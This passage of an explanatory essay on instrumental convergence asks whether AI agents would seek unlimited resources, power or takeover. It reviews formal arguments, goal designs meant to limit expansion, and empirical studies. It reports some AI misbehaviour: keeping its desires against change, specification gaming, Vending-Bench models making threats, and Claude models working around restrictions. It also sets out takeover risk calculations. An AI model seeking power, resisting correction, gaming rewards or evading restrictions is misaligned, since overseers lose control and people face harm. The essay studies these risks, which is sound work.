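The agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose two acts each have a certain outcome, and a third leads to either of two other outcomes with equal probability. If the value of each outcome is a random number drawn from the same bell curve, each certain act is best about 35 per cent of the time and the gamble about 30 per cent. The gamble is best less often because its value is the average of two random numbers, which is less often extreme than a single one.

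In many cases the agent is also likely to keep its current desires. Suppose it will later choose between two prizes, and changing its desires would commit it to the first. If it keeps them, it can have whichever prize it now prefers. If it also cares about whether its desires change, there are three possible outcomes, and it keeps its desires in two of them. Keeping them is then still best in two cases out of three, provided each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite.

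The third bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. For example, a game might offer ten prizes, one each day, and end when the agent takes one. The first prize is the agent's favourite in only one case out of ten, so the agent will usually wait.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or gathering resources. The preference for having later choices can even favour risking death. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. More possible plans begin with playing than with the safe option, so an agent that has random desires and sticks to its plans is much more likely to play.

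It is also unclear whether these biases would turn the agent against people. People might shut the agent down and end its choices, but they also force it to make decisions, so it might face fewer decisions in a world without them. Trying to eliminate people could also leave a lot to chance, since the result would depend on how they responded.

A bias can make a choice more likely without making it likely. If people pick a number between one and a billion, they choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they rarely choose either. But low odds aren't very reassuring when the harm is so large. Gallow also proves that an agent with four acts to choose from has at least a 12.5 per cent chance of choosing each one. Tarsney says that a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

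The strongest objection to Gallow's argument is that it treats the agent's desires as too random. Knowing how much the agent values a world with a million paperclips wouldn't help us predict how much it values one with a million and one. Real goals usually have more of a pattern, and many of those patterns would make resources useful. But this objection assumes something about the agent's goals, and Gallow's point is that the argument for power-seeking needs such an assumption.

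Gallow's results weaken the idea that almost any agent would have reason to seek resources. They don't affect a paperclip maximiser's reasons for seeking them, because the claim about open-ended goals already assumes a particular kind of goal.

### What does it mean to promote a goal?

When we say that resources promote a goal, we are comparing having them with some alternative. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the danger depends on what that alternative is.

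On Sharadin's account, doing one thing rather than another promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. Sharadin compares pairs of actions because comparing every action with a fixed baseline, such as doing nothing, gives wrong answers. For example, Artie has applied for a job at Princeton and will get it only by doing nothing more. Doing nothing clearly promotes Artie's goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Other fixed baselines fail in similar ways.

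A statement that one action serves most goals better than another can sound more alarming than it is. For almost any goal a man might have, he is more likely to achieve it by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. But this is a reason to fear him only if he has no other options.

Sharadin applies this to resources. An agent with almost any goal would do better by acquiring extreme amounts of resources than by acquiring none, but that is dangerous only if it must choose between the two. A guaranteed basic income for every agent, human or artificial, would prevent agents from facing that choice. The threat to people would come from agents acquiring extreme rather than moderate amounts, and many goals give no reason to do that. For example, Sharadin can buy a stick of gum as easily with one dollar as with a million.

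A defender could reply that the million helps slightly, since a single dollar might get lost on the way to the shop. Bostrom's agent that wants 32 paperclips keeps checking its work for a similar reason. Sharadin thinks such reasons are probably extremely weak. If so, even a small drawback would outweigh them.

Another reply is that most of the goals a superintelligence would actually have might require extreme resources. Sharadin answers that nobody has given a reason to believe this, and that Bostrom's argument was supposed to work even if we don't know the goals.

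Sharadin's argument bears most directly on the claim that an agent would keep acquiring resources without limit. The argument works well for many satiable goals but not for open-ended ones.

### Power as a range of possibilities

Tarsney defends part of the convergence thesis. In the model, an agent maximises expected utility, where utility is a number from 0 to 1 for how good an outcome is by the agent's own goals. Tarsney assumes that those goals are unknown, that no outcome is more likely than another to suit them, and that the agent isn't indifferent among all outcomes.

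Tarsney measures power by the range of probabilities an agent can bring about. One position gives more power than another if it lets the agent bring about everything the other does, and more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals would choose the more powerful position more than half the time. If the range is wider in every direction, so that the agent could do better whatever it wanted, the agent is practically certain to choose the more powerful position. Money, energy and computing power might come close to widening the range in this way, though Tarsney says this involves a good deal of idealization.

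Gallow suggests that such theorems may be trivial. Power is useful if an agent gives up nothing to get it, but so is the ability to dance the Macarena. Tarsney replies that the theorems also show that agents may give something up or take some risk to gain power. The two disagree less than it first appears, because in Tarsney's theorems the more powerful position rules out no options, and Tarsney agrees that this will rarely be true of real choices.

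Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict which positions agents with unknown goals would tend to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and two positions. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and make the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25 per cent, leaving each of the others at about 8 per cent.

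An agent that dislikes one outcome and values the other nine equally would prefer the position that rules out the bad one, where its expected utility is 1 rather than about 0.92. An agent that values only one outcome would prefer the position that makes that outcome more likely, where its expected utility is 0.25 rather than 0.11. We can't tell which position an agent would see as more powerful without knowing more about its goals.

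The prediction that an agent will seek power is stronger if the agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. That ability would help with almost any goal. In a world where even the most powerful agents face strong rivals, seeking power carries large risks, so the convergence thesis may predict little.

An agent can gain power without taking it from others. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept any topping another suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the order without reducing anyone else's. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power comes at least partly at the others' expense. A paperclip maximiser and the people whose land it wants would be in that situation.

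Even nearly absolute power may not be worth seeking if an agent's prospects are already good. Suppose a successful bid for power would give the agent a utility of 1, and a failed one 0. If it expected 0.6 without trying, it should try only if its chance of success were above 60 per cent. If it expected 0.999, as an agent with a modest goal might, it would need a chance above 99.9 per cent.

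## Which goals would let an agent stop?

Several features of a goal could make an agent stop gathering resources. Most work only if gathering more has some downside by the agent's own standards.

### A fixed target

The simplest feature of a goal that might let an agent stop is a fixed number. In Bostrom's example, an agent that wants 32 paperclips needs only about three metres of wire to make them, but it can always find a reason to check again, because it may have miscounted or one clip may not meet the specification. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI that only wants a particular car to be red. It could always spend a little more energy making sure the car is red, and build defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue.

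Whether such an agent stops depends on what it loses by continuing to check. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has missed its target, and each doubling of its checking equipment halves that chance. The first doubling lowers the chance of failure by 1 in 2,000, the second by 1 in 4,000, and so on. The gain never reaches zero, so if the agent loses nothing by adding equipment, it never stops.

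Now suppose that each doubling of its equipment is as bad for the agent as a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure. The sixth doubling is worthwhile because it lowers the chance of failure by 1 in 64,000. The seventh would lower it by only 1 in 128,000, so the agent stops after six, with 64 times its original equipment.

A constant cost per doubling may be too low, since each doubling takes twice as much equipment as the last. If the cost also doubled each time, the agent would stop after three doublings. But Bostrom expects resources to get cheaper as technology improves. If each doubling cost half as much as the one before, the cost would fall as fast as the gain and the agent would never stop.

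A designer can also write the stopping point into the goal. *AISC project: SatisfIA – AI that satisfies without overdoing it* describes agents that aim for a target range instead of maximising anything. For example, an AI butler might have to make 100 to 150 ml of tea at 70 to 80°C, within ten minutes, using at most $1 worth of resources and with at least a 95 per cent chance of success. Once the butler is 95 per cent sure, it has no reason to check again, and the $1 limit rules out large projects such as building a laboratory.

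### Diminishing returns

A goal without a target can still make extra resources almost worthless. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), recommend training AI systems to value wealth roughly according to this formula:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the agent's wealth in dollars, and α (alpha) sets how quickly the returns diminish. Utility never reaches 1. If α is 0.01, $100 gives a utility of about 0.63 and $1,000 gives about 0.99995. Gaining the rest of the universe would then add less than 0.00005, so an agent with $1,000 wouldn't try if trying carried a 1 in 20,000 chance of losing everything.

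Such an agent is risk-averse, meaning that it prefers a smaller, surer gain to a gamble with a higher average payoff. Thornley and MacAskill compare a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe with a 51 per cent chance of receiving a payment. An agent that valued every dollar equally would choose the payment only if it were worth nearly the whole universe. With α at 0.01, about $394 is enough. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the agent would need about $3.94 million, still a tiny part of what a successful takeover would bring. Thornley and MacAskill want to use such payments to buy cooperation, but the small sums also show how little the agent cares about getting more.

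An agent can be too risk-averse. A very risk-averse agent would rather steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success than accept a 51 per cent chance of earning $394. Thornley and MacAskill argue that risk aversion wouldn't lead their agent to attempt a takeover to prevent disasters, because it would care almost as much about softening a disaster as about preventing it. It would therefore still prefer a likely small payment to a less likely takeover.

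They concede that the method fails with an AI that is nearly certain a takeover would succeed. The curve flattens but keeps rising, so taking more when there is no risk is always slightly better than stopping. They answer that weaker AIs will come first and could help make later ones safe. That may be a good reason to try the method, but the method doesn't restrain a superintelligence that is already free to act and faces no serious opposition.

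Some current models show mild risk aversion. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that, at the lowest stakes, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 would give up about 5 per cent of a gamble's average value to avoid the risk, rising to roughly 15 per cent at $10 million. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, were close to risk-neutral at all stakes.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to train four models to be risk-averse, using a written description of such a character. They then changed how the choices were presented, for example by replacing numerical probabilities with words such as "likely". The best-trained versions of two Qwen models made the intended choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time on average, while models trained on examples of such choices did so 46 to 57 per cent of the time. The method worked less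 well elsewhere, and one Gemma model became too cautious on every question that tested for the right degree of risk aversion. Nobody can safely test whether a model would stay risk-averse if it had a real opportunity to take over the world.

### Deadlines and impatience

A deadline limits how far an agent can usefully expand. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible by the end of the year has no use for another star, because the nearest one is more than four light-years away.

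An agent with a one-year deadline may still have a use for everything nearby. If its machines double every month, one tonne of machines becomes about 4,000 tonnes after twelve doublings. If they double every week, 52 doublings would produce more than four million billion tonnes, if the Earth could supply the materials and energy. A deadline also gives the agent a reason to hurry, and the quickest way to get steel may be to take it from somebody else's factory. Machines that copy themselves may also keep running after the deadline. A short deadline is therefore most useful when growth is slow and the agent's machines stop when it passes.

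Discounting works more gradually. Suppose an agent values all paperclips equally except that it prefers them sooner. It can use its machines to make paperclips now or to build more machines. If its stock of machines grows at rate g and its discount rate is r, a year of building multiplies the present value of its eventual output by e^(g−r), so building is worthwhile only while g is greater than r. At a growth rate of 7 per cent, an agent with a discount rate of 5 per cent keeps building, while one with a discount rate of 10 per cent starts making paperclips at once.

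But an agent that stops investing may still take things. Even a very impatient agent has a reason to seize a pile of scrap metal that it can turn into paperclips this afternoon.

Discounting matters more in space, where growth has to slow down. Nothing travels faster than light, so the radius of the region an agent controls can grow at most in proportion to time, and its volume at most as the cube of time. After t years, a volume growing as the cube of time has a growth rate of 3/t per year. This falls below a discount rate of 1 per cent after 300 years, and below a rate of 0.001 per cent after 300,000 years.

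Any constant discount rate eventually outweighs the gains from expansion, because exponential discounting outpaces cubic growth. At 1 per cent a year, a region that takes 3,000 years to fill has a thousand times the volume of one that takes 300 years, but only about two billionths of the present value. The agent would therefore be willing to give up almost nothing today for the ability to reach the larger region.

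The expansion could continue after 300 years, because the agent also discounts the resources that later launches would use. Most of its machines might switch to making paperclips while a few at the edge kept spreading, as long as each launch brought in enough, after discounting, to replace the resources it used. A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need more than forty years to reach the nearest star. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, it would have to bring in about seventy times the resources used to build and launch it, which may not be much for a machine that can copy itself across a planetary system.

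### Penalties for side effects

If an agent keeps going because taking more costs it nothing, designers could add a cost. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), express this as

U = u − μR

Here u measures success at the task, R measures the agent's impact on the world, and μ (mu) sets how much the impact counts. Armstrong and Levinstein put no maximum on R, but they give u a maximum that the agent can come close to without much difficulty. If u had no maximum, a large enough pile of paperclips could make up for any amount of damage.

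The penalty could stop the endless checking. Suppose completing the task is worth 1, so removing a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure is worth at most 0.001. If taking over a power station to power more tests adds 5 to the penalty, the agent won't do it.

The hard part is measuring impact. *Low impact agency* (2023) reviews one proposal, which is to choose a set of unrelated goals and measure how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve each of them. Suppose the agent could score 10, 10 and 20 on three such goals if it did nothing, and 15, 15 and 30 if it acquired a factory. The changes add up to 20, half of the original total of 40, so the impact is 0.5. Because gains count as well as losses, the measure discourages an agent from amassing power or improving itself.

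Comparing the world with its starting state can go wrong, because some things change whatever the agent does. An agent that had to keep everything as it was might stop people from eating their dinner. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) tested simple learning agents in small grid worlds and found that some penalties for side effects caused this kind of interference. One remedy is to compare the effects of each action with the effects of doing nothing at that moment. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes another, in which the system asks a human overseer which features of its surroundings it may change.

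Useful work often has large effects, so a penalty strict enough to prevent every dangerous plan might also prevent a cure for cancer, which would change millions of lives. Turning a planet into machinery would change much more, so a wide range of penalties may rule that out and still allow the cure. But that depends on the measure of effects being right, since a superintelligence would look for destructive plans that score low on it.

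### Settling for good enough

A satisficer looks for an option that is good enough rather than the best one. Armstrong argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that such agents may be about as dangerous as maximisers. A satisficer whose target is an expected nine paperclips meets this target once it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten. But it could also meet the target by turning itself into a maximiser, which would produce at least as many paperclips on average. If rewriting itself is easier than devising a complicated plan, this may be the first good-enough option it finds.

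One commenter on Armstrong's post gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally the Satisficer, whose target is also nine, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine or turn them down and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so her average would be only 8.5. If she became a maximiser before the toss, she would wait for the ten and average nine, which meets her target.

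Other commenters replied that this depends on how one defines "good enough". Armstrong's satisficer sets a target for the average number of paperclips. It would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the average is ten. An agent that gives no credit for paperclips beyond the ninth would reject that gamble and make nine. It would gain nothing by becoming a maximiser of unlimited paperclips, though it would still face the checking problem. Another suggestion was to penalise the agent for excess paperclips.

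Even if a satisficer has no need to become a maximiser, its goal doesn't determine which good-enough plan it chooses. Making nine paperclips by hand meets the target, and so does building a factory that goes on to consume the Earth. If the agent considers easy plans first and stops at the first that works, it will probably make the paperclips by hand, but its safety then comes from the order of its search.

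Yudkowsky and Soares object that a lazy agent might build a hard-working one. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they compare it to a person who hates work and sees a chance to create a servant who will do all of it from then on. They also predict that an AI developed until it could cure cancer wouldn't stay lazy, because planning to push the world in some direction is simpler than planning to push it only a little and to build nothing that pushes harder. They base this judgement on past research and don't offer a proof.

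One option is to give the agent goals for which too much is as bad as too little, as with body temperature. *Why Modelling Multi-Objective Homeostasis Is Essential for AI Alignment* argues that an agent with several such goals should build only helpers that respect all of them. If it built a helper to make a wall, it would want the helper to stop before the work harmed its other goals. A lazy agent that cares only about finishing the wall has no such reason to be careful about its helper.

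Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, a more precise way to settle for good enough. According to MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015), it starts with a distribution of possible actions, such as one weighted by how likely a person is to take each action. It then ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top 10 per cent, or some other fraction. Seizing a country's power stations might rank very high, but people rarely do it, so the quantilizer probably won't either. For the same reason, it is unlikely to hand its work over to a maximiser.

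A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth of actions can make any action at most ten times as likely as it was in the original distribution. If one human-like action in a million would be catastrophic, its chance of picking a catastrophic one is at most 1 in 100,000. If it picks from the top hundredth, the limit is 1 in 10,000.

The guarantee weakens over a series of choices. If each of six separate choices can make an action ten times as likely, a particular sequence of six can become a million times as likely. The guarantee is also only as good as the starting distribution. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extend the power-seeking results to quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution, in which every outcome is equally likely. Picking at random therefore isn't enough to prevent power-seeking, which must already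 be rare in the starting distribution.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trustworthy distribution would come from, and warns that choosing from a smaller top fraction may seem to improve performance until the system suddenly fails. It also doubts that a quantilizer would build successors that are quantilizers. Staying close to what people do also makes a system less useful, since it will rarely find plans that no person would think of.

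*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models agents that pursue an imperfect version of what people want. In this model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises such a goal causes a catastrophe unless the goal contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. But an agent that has to stay near a set of safe starting policies can use the same imperfect goal to do better than people do at present.

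### One insatiable preference among many

The other things an agent cares about might also limit how far it pursues an open-ended goal. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would help much, because they think one insatiable preference makes the whole set insatiable. Even if the output of one nuclear power plant could satisfy nearly all of an AI's preferences, they expect the AI to "prefer to use all of the universe's remaining resources" on the one left unsatisfied.

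Suppose an agent gets 1 point for every Moon's worth of matter that it turns into paperclips, with no upper limit, and 5 points for leaving the Moon as it is. Mining the Moon would gain 1 point and lose 5, so the agent leaves it alone, even while it takes apart everything else in the solar system. Its choice depends on how much the Moon itself would add, however much it could gain from the rest of the universe.

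An agent with one insatiable preference never finishes, but it need not use everything, because its other preferences may give it reasons to spare some things. Those preferences protect only the things they are about. If an agent's only other preference is to preserve the Moon, it has no reason to spare Mars, and a random collection of preferences might protect nothing that people value.

As in the Benson-Tilsen and Soares model, the protection also fails if using the protected thing brings a large enough gain elsewhere. If mining the Moon first let the agent reach ten more Moons' worth of matter it could never otherwise get, it would gain 11 points and lose only 5.

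Risk, however, can give an agent a reason not to pursue an open-ended goal. Suppose satiable preferences that are already satisfied account for 90 per cent of an agent's utility, and an open-ended preference accounts for the other 10 per cent. As in Tarsney's example of a bid for power, the agent should gamble what it has only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. Without the satisfied preferences, it would have nothing to lose and should try however small its chance of success.

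Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) considers a similar mixture, in which 90 per cent of an AI's preferences are easily satisfied and 10 per cent are ambitious. Once developers satisfy the easy ones, the AI acts almost entirely on the ambitious ones. It is still much more reluctant to risk getting caught than a wholly ambitious AI would be, because it could lose what it already has. An agent with one insatiable preference will therefore keep looking for opportunities, but it may not take risky ones.

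A goal that can be fully satisfied can still be too large to be safe. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI might need only a few solar systems to satisfy its goal and still destroy the Earth and everyone on it before stopping, because it would start there.

### What expansion costs the agent

All these calculations depend on the resources and risks involved in taking more. Building a probe uses resources, and the attempt might fail or reveal the agent to someone who could stop it. New technology can also be dangerous to its owner. Bostrom notes that even an agent with no rivals might avoid developing some technologies if it wasn't sure of remaining stable, since those technologies could make a later breakdown worse.

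Delay can also make distant material less valuable to an agent. If the agent cares only about its home planet, material from 500 light-years away is no use until it arrives, at least a thousand years after the agent sends for it. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, the material would be worth about one part in 22,000 of the same material at home today.

Distance also makes copies harder to control. A machine ten light-years away must wait at least twenty years for an answer, so it has to make most decisions by itself. Its goals may come to differ from the original's because it learns different things, changes its own design, or was copied with errors. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to want better versions of itself only if it can make sure they share its preferences.

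Suppose that each time a probe copies itself, the original and the copy each have a one in a million chance of acquiring a different goal, which they pass on to their own copies. After thirty rounds of doubling, there would be about a billion probes, and about 32,000 of them would have goals that the original agent didn't choose. Better error correction could make that number much smaller, but the agent would have to trust it over enormous distances and times.

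An agent with an open-ended goal would probably accept this, because it would lose only about 0.003 per cent of its paperclips if the altered probes spread no faster than the others and didn't fight them. An agent that only wanted to keep one car red would have more reason to worry, because any of the 32,000 altered probes might return and interfere with the car. It might do better to stay at home, unless it feared that someone else's probes would arrive first.

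## Do AI systems come to have open-ended goals?

The paperclip maximiser is imagined with a goal from the start, whereas real AI systems acquire any goals they have indirectly, through training. Developers first train a large language model to continue text, using a vast amount of writing, and then reward it for good answers and finished tasks. The claim that a system would convert everything around it applies only if the system comes out of training with an open-ended goal and then pursues it consistently for a long time.

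### Does consistency lead to maximising?

The best-known argument that capable systems will become maximisers rests on a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. Suppose an agent choosing between gambles meets four conditions: it can compare any two gambles, its preferences don't run in circles, a small enough change in the probabilities doesn't reverse a clear preference, and adding the same chance of some third result to both gambles doesn't change which one it prefers. Then every outcome can be given a number so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value.

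An agent that violates these conditions can end up worse off, like Omohundro's traveller, who keeps circling between three cities. Supporters of this "coherence argument" infer that learning or self-improvement will remove the inconsistencies and so turn a capable enough system into a maximiser.

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, doubts that the repairs must lead there. In *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* (2022), Grace imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears, and decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, but now values bananas, oranges and pears equally. Grace suspects that such failed repairs are rarer than successful ones but isn't sure.

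Some departures from the conditions may also do no harm. Suppose an agent has no preference between a week in Oslo and a week in Rome, and still has none when $10 is added to the Rome trip. It might swap Rome plus $10 for Oslo, and then Oslo for Rome, ending up $10 poorer. Elliott Thornley points out that the agent can prevent this by never taking an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. It still doesn't rank Oslo against Rome, so no single set of numbers describes what it wants. The philosopher Adam Bales likewise argues that an agent can avoid exploitation without maximising expected utility. Thorstad cites Bales's doubts because many arguments for power-seeking assume that AI systems are well described as optimising goals.

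The theorem also doesn't determine which outcomes get the high numbers. If an outcome can be an entire history of the world, any behaviour maximises some function. For example, a kettle that boils once and switches off maximises a function that assigns 1 to histories in which it does exactly that and 0 to all others. Acquiring more resources would not increase the function's value. Greater consistency would make a system better at pursuing an open-ended goal it already had, but it wouldn't give the system such a goal.

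### What companies want to buy

Commercial demand is probably a better reason to expect systems that pursue goals. A leading version of the power-seeking argument, which Thorstad takes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, includes the premise that there will be strong incentives to build powerful systems that plan and act by themselves. A company that wants to hand over a month's work needs software that will stay on the task all month. Training for such jobs rewards persistence, because a system that gives up at the first obstacle finishes fewer of them. Persistence can go too far. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

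Most paid work consists of tasks that can be finished, such as fixing a bug or filing a tax return. The exceptions are jobs such as running a shop or managing investments, where the owner would nearly always like a bit more profit.

Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that even very advanced AI could be a large collection of services rather than a single agent with its own goals. Each service would deliver a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. For a new bridge, one service might propose designs, another might test their strength, and a third might estimate their costs, after which people would choose. The design service wouldn't need the goal of getting the bridge built. Drexler thought that such services could also do the research that produces better services, so AI could improve quickly without any system having that improvement as a goal.

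The weak point in Drexler's argument is its reliance on people to make the choices. People are slow, so a firm that replaces them with an agent may outcompete one that doesn't. Anyone with access to the services could also deliberately combine them into an agent. Drexler therefore gives good reason to think that superhuman work doesn't require open-ended goals, but much weaker reason to think that nobody will build a system with one.

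One of Grace's points holds despite this objection. Economic pressure favours systems that get useful things done, and systems that pursue goals loosely, as people do, may be enough. A good manager, for example, plans, adapts and remembers what the project is for, but still stops work at the end of the day.

### Understanding a goal and having it

Thorstad quotes Stuart Russell's example of a goal gone wrong, in which people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it gives every living person several tumours, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was far from the best available, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model listed sensible research strategies. Thorstad then asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with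 tumours. The reply was no, because the point of a cure was to save lives and reduce suffering.

Thorstad argues that a flawed instruction is most dangerous when designers have to write the machine's whole goal as a formula. Language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including most of what people would think too obvious to put in an instruction.

Thorstad accepts that training goes wrong in smaller ways. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly unwatered tomatoes, put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see them. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. But an agent that slightly overvalued green tea would also count as misaligned, and nobody would worry about it. Thorstad says a catastrophe requires a system that either gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people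 or values something else so much that a feasible amount of it outweighs that harm. He sees nothing close to this in current systems, and he expects mistakes like the one with the keys to become rarer as training covers more kinds of situation.

The usual reply is that understanding a value isn't the same as holding it. A con artist, for example, has to understand honesty well to deceive people. GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that it knows what people would object to, and some evidence about how it behaves in a conversation. It is much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do while carrying out a plan that nobody could stop. The key collector failed because training had reinforced collecting keys, which usually went along with opening chests, and not because it lacked an explanation of what chests are for.

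Thorstad's argument also largely doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's own version of the paperclip story, in which nobody asked for paperclips. Thorstad makes a strong case against the idea of a machine that takes its orders too literally. But for a system that knows what people meant and pursues something else, Thorstad shows only that nobody has yet demonstrated a large gap between the system's goals and what people meant, and how large that gap becomes is an empirical question.

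### Can a language model keep a balance?

In one small set of tests, models appeared to understand a balanced goal and then stopped pursuing it. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in four text-only simulations. Each run lasted 100 steps, with ten runs per model. At every step, the model saw the full history and a separate score for each objective, and replied with one or two whole numbers.

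In the simplest simulation of a body-like system, the model had to keep a level near a target, as the body does with blood sugar. Each unit it consumed earned 1 point, and random changes lowered the level by about one unit a step on average. Whenever the level was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points per step for every unit of distance. At 12 units too high, it lost 120 points a step, so consuming far too much always lost more points than it earned. A second version had two such levels. A third simulation involved harvesting a resource that grew back faster when more of it was left.

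In the fourth, the model divided up to 10 units a step between two stocks, which started at 110 and 120. Extra units earned less as a stock grew, and the model lost points for any imbalance between the stocks. A model that put everything into the larger stock for ten steps would, on the tenth step, earn about 4.7 points for the harvest and lose 54 for the imbalance.

The models sometimes succeeded for a whole run, but in many runs they behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then went wrong. They pushed a level far past its target, sometimes by growing amounts, or pursued one objective and neglected the other even as penalties accumulated. The behaviour the designers wanted also scored best, so the models weren't gaming the scores. They also hadn't run out of memory, because the history was still far shorter than they could read.

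This looks like a satiable goal turning into an open-ended one, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare the pattern to a runaway optimiser. They also offer another explanation, that the models were copying their own earlier moves. A model that has answered "5" a dozen times is likely to answer "5" again. The difference matters because a maximiser that ran out of supplies would look for more, while a system stuck in a habit would probably go on answering "5". The simulations could not distinguish between the two. Pihlakas and Kuriakose found the patterns by reading logs by hand, so the study is better evidence that the drift occurs than of how often it occurs.

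Business simulations come closer to giving a model an open-ended goal, because a business can always make more money. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had language models run a simulated vending machine for a long period, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a small daily fee. Some runs made good profits. In others, the model misread a delivery date or lost track of an order and never recovered. One model treated the daily fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe the models' messages as increasingly threatening after setbacks.

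The models did badly because they lost track of the business, not because they pursued profit too well. Threats are still a crude way of seeking power, though, and a person who received one might not care whether a stable goal lay behind it. These models also date from early 2025 or before, and the best current ones can keep to a task for far longer.

### Do better models fail more consistently?

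If a system had a stable goal that its makers didn't intend, it should fail in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *The Hot Mess of AI* by asking models the same questions repeatedly.

Their method splits error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues call the share of a model's error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always outputs 110 has a squared error of 100, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that outputs 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same average squared error, but because its outputs average 100, all of the error comes from variance and its error-incoherence is 1.

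For most questions, the researchers collected at least 30 answers from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI should behave in risky situations. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held even when the researchers compared a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

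The effect of model size was more mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate toy experiment, the researchers trained models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

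Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, the claim about open-ended goals would be much weaker, because a system that keeps changing direction is unlikely to complete a project as large as dismantling Mercury.

Critics on LessWrong disputed that the measurements support the conclusion. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the technical meaning of "incoherence" has little to do with the ordinary one. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as extremely incoherent because nearly all its error comes from variance, even though it hardly ever makes an error. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't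 settle which conclusion to draw. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure lumps together failures with different causes and remedies.

Members of the research team replied in the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. One conceded that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence and that "coherence" had been a confusing word, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. Another defended the main finding, arguing that if a powerful model's rare failures are mostly variance, any wrong goal it pursues will probably differ from run to run, which is better than pursuing the same wrong goal every time.

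That defence is fair but limited. Every task in the main experiments had a known right answer, and the researchers believed that the training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They say that where training rewards the wrong thing, they would expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve. The experiments weren't designed to cover that case, which is the one people worry about with an open-ended goal.

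An incoherent agent can still be dangerous. A commenter on the same post observed that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but much more capable. Another argued that an agent might disempower a more coherent but less intelligent rival without first making itself more coherent. The same commenter added that the more open-ended an agent's values are, the more reason it has to invest early in its own coherence. If that is right, incoherence in today's models may be weak evidence about a superintelligence that already had an open-ended goal and could redesign itself.

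### The Riemann hypothesis, proved

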